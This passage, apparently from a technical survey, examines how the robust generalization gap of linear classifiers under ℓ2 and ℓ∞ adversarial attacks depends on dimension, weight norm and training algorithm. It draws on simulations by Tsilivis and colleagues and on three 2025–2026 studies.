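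Apart from random variation, the curve for d = 3,136 is therefore the curve for d = 784 with the horizontal axis compressed by a factor of two. The two curves meet at ε = 0, and elsewhere they differ only because a stronger attack widens the gap. More generally, replacing each pixel with m copies divided by √m has the same effect as multiplying ε by √m. For p = 2, the attack term contains d and ε only in the product ε√d, so the experiment agrees with the theorem but cannot separate the effect of the number of pixels from the effect of the attack's strength relative to the pixels.

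The relation is only approximate for the small images. A patch of four equal pixels becomes one pixel of twice the value, which halves the attack's relative strength. But the small images lose some information, because a patch with values (1, 0, 0, 0) and a patch with four values of 0.5 both become a single pixel of value 1. A linear classifier on the small images also has a quarter as many weights. For both reasons, the gap on the small images can differ from the gap on the originals even at ε = 0.

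The two other enlargements considered earlier do not make the trained classifier easier to attack:

- Copy each pixel into a 2 × 2 patch without halving it. If wⱼ is now the plain sum of the four weights, the score is again ⟨w,x⟩, and the smallest possible ‖v‖₁ is ‖w‖₁. The best classifier has the same robust margins as before.
- Add a blank border. The border pixels are zero in every training image, so gradient descent from zero never gives them any weight. The trained classifier, its robust accuracy and its gap are all unchanged, even though T doubles.

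### Adding noise instead of copies

One can test the effect of dimension separately by adding uninformative coordinates while keeping the informative ones and the attack fixed. A simple example, which can be worked out by hand, uses the two-Gaussian model with noise σ = 1. Sixteen coordinates have mean 0.5 times the label, and the rest are pure noise. The learner sets w to the average of yᵢxᵢ over 100 examples, and the attack has radius 0.1.

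Each noise coordinate of w is typically only 0.08 in absolute value, but the attack subtracts 0.008 from the margin for each one. The next table gives approximate errors from the formulas in the previous section.

| d | Ordinary test error | Robust training error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 5% | 6% | 24% |
| 784 | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| 3,136 | 25% | 5% | nearly 100% |

Here the robust gap grows with d, from about 17 points to about 95, while the signal stays the same. A classifier that used only the sixteen informative coordinates would have a robust test error of about 6% at every d. The growth depends on the learner putting weight on uninformative coordinates, and a method that avoids them would remove most of the growth.

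### The norm that training favours

A learner may avoid such coordinates even without an explicit penalty, because many classifiers fit the data and the training algorithm affects which one is found. Gradient descent tends to find one with a small ℓ2 norm, while coordinate descent and gradient descent on weights written as wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ² tend to find one with a small ℓ1 norm.

Tsilivis and colleagues compared these three methods in simulations with d = 512 and training sets of 64 to 1,024 examples. The label of each input x was the sign of ⟨w\*,x⟩, where w\* is a target vector. Dense targets or inputs had standard Gaussian entries, while sparse ones had an average of four nonzero entries, each equal to 1 or −1.

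They first ran coordinate descent without an attack to estimate ε\*, the largest ℓ∞ radius at which some linear classifier still correctly classifies every training example. They then trained each method at several values of ε below ε\*, stopping at the same training loss, and evaluated it on 512² = 262,144 new examples. Nearly every run reached 100% robust training accuracy, and the exceptions, some runs with sparse inputs, came close. The gap is therefore also the robust test error, which avoids the ambiguity of the MNIST penalty experiment.

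The next table compares what their bounds predict with what they measured. The last column refers to training and testing under attack.

| Target and inputs | Prediction from the bounds | Measured without an attack | Measured under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| both dense | ℓ2 slightly better without an attack, similar as ε grows | all methods similar | ℓ1 methods better, by over 20 points with few examples |
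| sparse target, dense inputs | ℓ1 better at every ε | ℓ1 methods better | their lead is larger |
| dense target, sparse inputs | ℓ2 better at every ε | gradient descent better | gradient descent can stay ahead |

The first row is the surprising one, because the choice of algorithm hardly mattered without an attack and the bounds did not predict a large difference under attack. Tsilivis and colleagues remark that the ℓ1 methods did better than the bounds predicted, but do not explain why.

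One likely reason is that the bounds assume a target that withstands every attack, and the simulated data break this assumption. Some Gaussian inputs always lie close to the target's decision boundary, so the assumption fails for every positive ε, and the violation is severe when there are few examples. For 64 examples in 512 dimensions, the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm has an ℓ1 norm of about 6.8, so ε\* is at least about 0.15. At a quarter of that radius, 0.037, the dense target misclassifies about half of all new inputs under attack. Soft-thresholding the target at 1, which keeps about a third of its weights, lowers its robust error to about 36%, so a sparser classifier can be more robust than the target that produced the labels. With more examples ε\* falls, so the attack reduces the dense target's accuracy less.

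The case where the target and inputs are both sparse is harder to interpret because the main text gives both an average of four nonzero entries, while the appendix describes Gaussian inputs. Under the main text's description, if the nonzero positions were independent, about 97% of inputs would share no nonzero coordinate with the target, so their inner product with it would be zero and their label undefined. The appendix also swaps the descriptions of the two mixed settings. The table above follows the main text.

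Averaged over training set sizes, the advantage of coordinate descent over gradient descent grew as ε rose from 0 to ε\*/4. It must shrink again near ε\*, where the two algorithms' solutions coincide.

The better algorithm also differed between robust and ordinary test error. With a dense target and dense inputs, gradient descent trained at ε\*/2 had a smaller gap than coordinate descent on unperturbed inputs but a larger gap under attack, so the robust gap alone isn't enough to choose an algorithm when both kinds of error matter.

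For a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attacks, these results favour a method that keeps the ℓ1 norm small when few examples are available and the useful features are sparse, or when the attack is strong enough to cancel many weak features. Gradient descent is better when the target is dense and each input has few nonzero coordinates. Tsilivis and colleagues found coordinate descent difficult to run at large ε, and it is slow for large models because it changes one weight at a time. Gradient descent on the rewritten weights is an alternative.

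The advice does not carry over directly to neural networks. Sign descent is the ℓ∞ version of steepest descent and changes every weight by the same amount. In networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart at ε = 0.2, it beat gradient descent by an average of 4.11 points over three runs, though both methods reached 100% robust training accuracy. In convolutional networks, gradient descent did better.

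These simulations show that the norm of the trained classifier matters. They varied sparsity, ε and the number of examples but kept d at 512, so they do not measure how the gap grows with d.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Few recent experiments seem to vary d, sparsity or the weight norm in a linear classifier and also measure the robust gap. The three studies below test related questions.

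*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies linear classifiers when n and d grow together in a fixed ratio. It distinguishes all successful attacks from "consistent" ones, which leave the true label unchanged. The error rates for all attacks and for consistent attacks start at the same value when n/d is small, but the consistent rate falls faster as n/d rises. An ℓ2 attack of length about 1/√d can flip half of the labels, and ℓ2 attacks produced higher robust errors than ℓ∞ attacks even after accounting for the difference in their budgets. The results describe robust error on new data as a function of n/d, so they do not show whether the gap between this error and the training error grows with d when n and ε are fixed.

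The second study, *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting* (Wang, Wang and Chen, 2026), changes the loss function and keeps the number of coordinates fixed. It uses Gaussian data with one informative coordinate and 32 noise coordinates, under an ℓ2 attack. It compares the classifier that minimises the robust ramp loss with the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, scaled to the same ℓ2 norm. The best classifier gives the noise coordinates no weight, but both learned classifiers give them some.

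With 8,192 examples, a ramp of width 1 and ε = 0.25, the squared weight on the noise coordinates was about 27 times as large for the ramp loss as for the average. Their formula predicts 28. Part of the difference arises because the ramp loss uses only examples whose robust margin lies between 0 and the ramp width, about 19% of the sample. The rest arises because, at a fixed ℓ2 norm, shifting a little weight to the noise coordinates does little harm. The shift lowers the average margin but also makes the margin less variable, since these coordinates are much less noisy than the informative one.

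The disadvantage depends on the ramp width. The ratio of excess classification errors under attack fell from about 27 at width 1 to 0.95 at width 5. The disadvantage also shrinks as the training radius grows, with the predicted ratio of squared noise weights falling from 70 at radius 0 to 28 at 0.25 and 14 at 0.5. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the disadvantage to the loss and the norm constraint rather than to robustness in general. It was small in absolute terms, with a predicted excess ramp loss of about 0.00005 at this sample size. Their theory keeps d fixed as n grows, and they list growing dimension as an open problem.

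The third study, *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026), concerns neural networks, but its theory includes linear classifiers. It reports that the difference between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity "does not blow up" with depth, width or input dimension in a classification experiment. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack, Chu's bound on the change in the loss is proportional to ε times the largest ℓ1 norm in the class. This bound is independent of d only if the ℓ1 norm stays bounded as d grows, the same condition as in Yin and colleagues' theorem. The experiment compares the two complexities, so it does not show how the gap between training and test accuracy changes with d.
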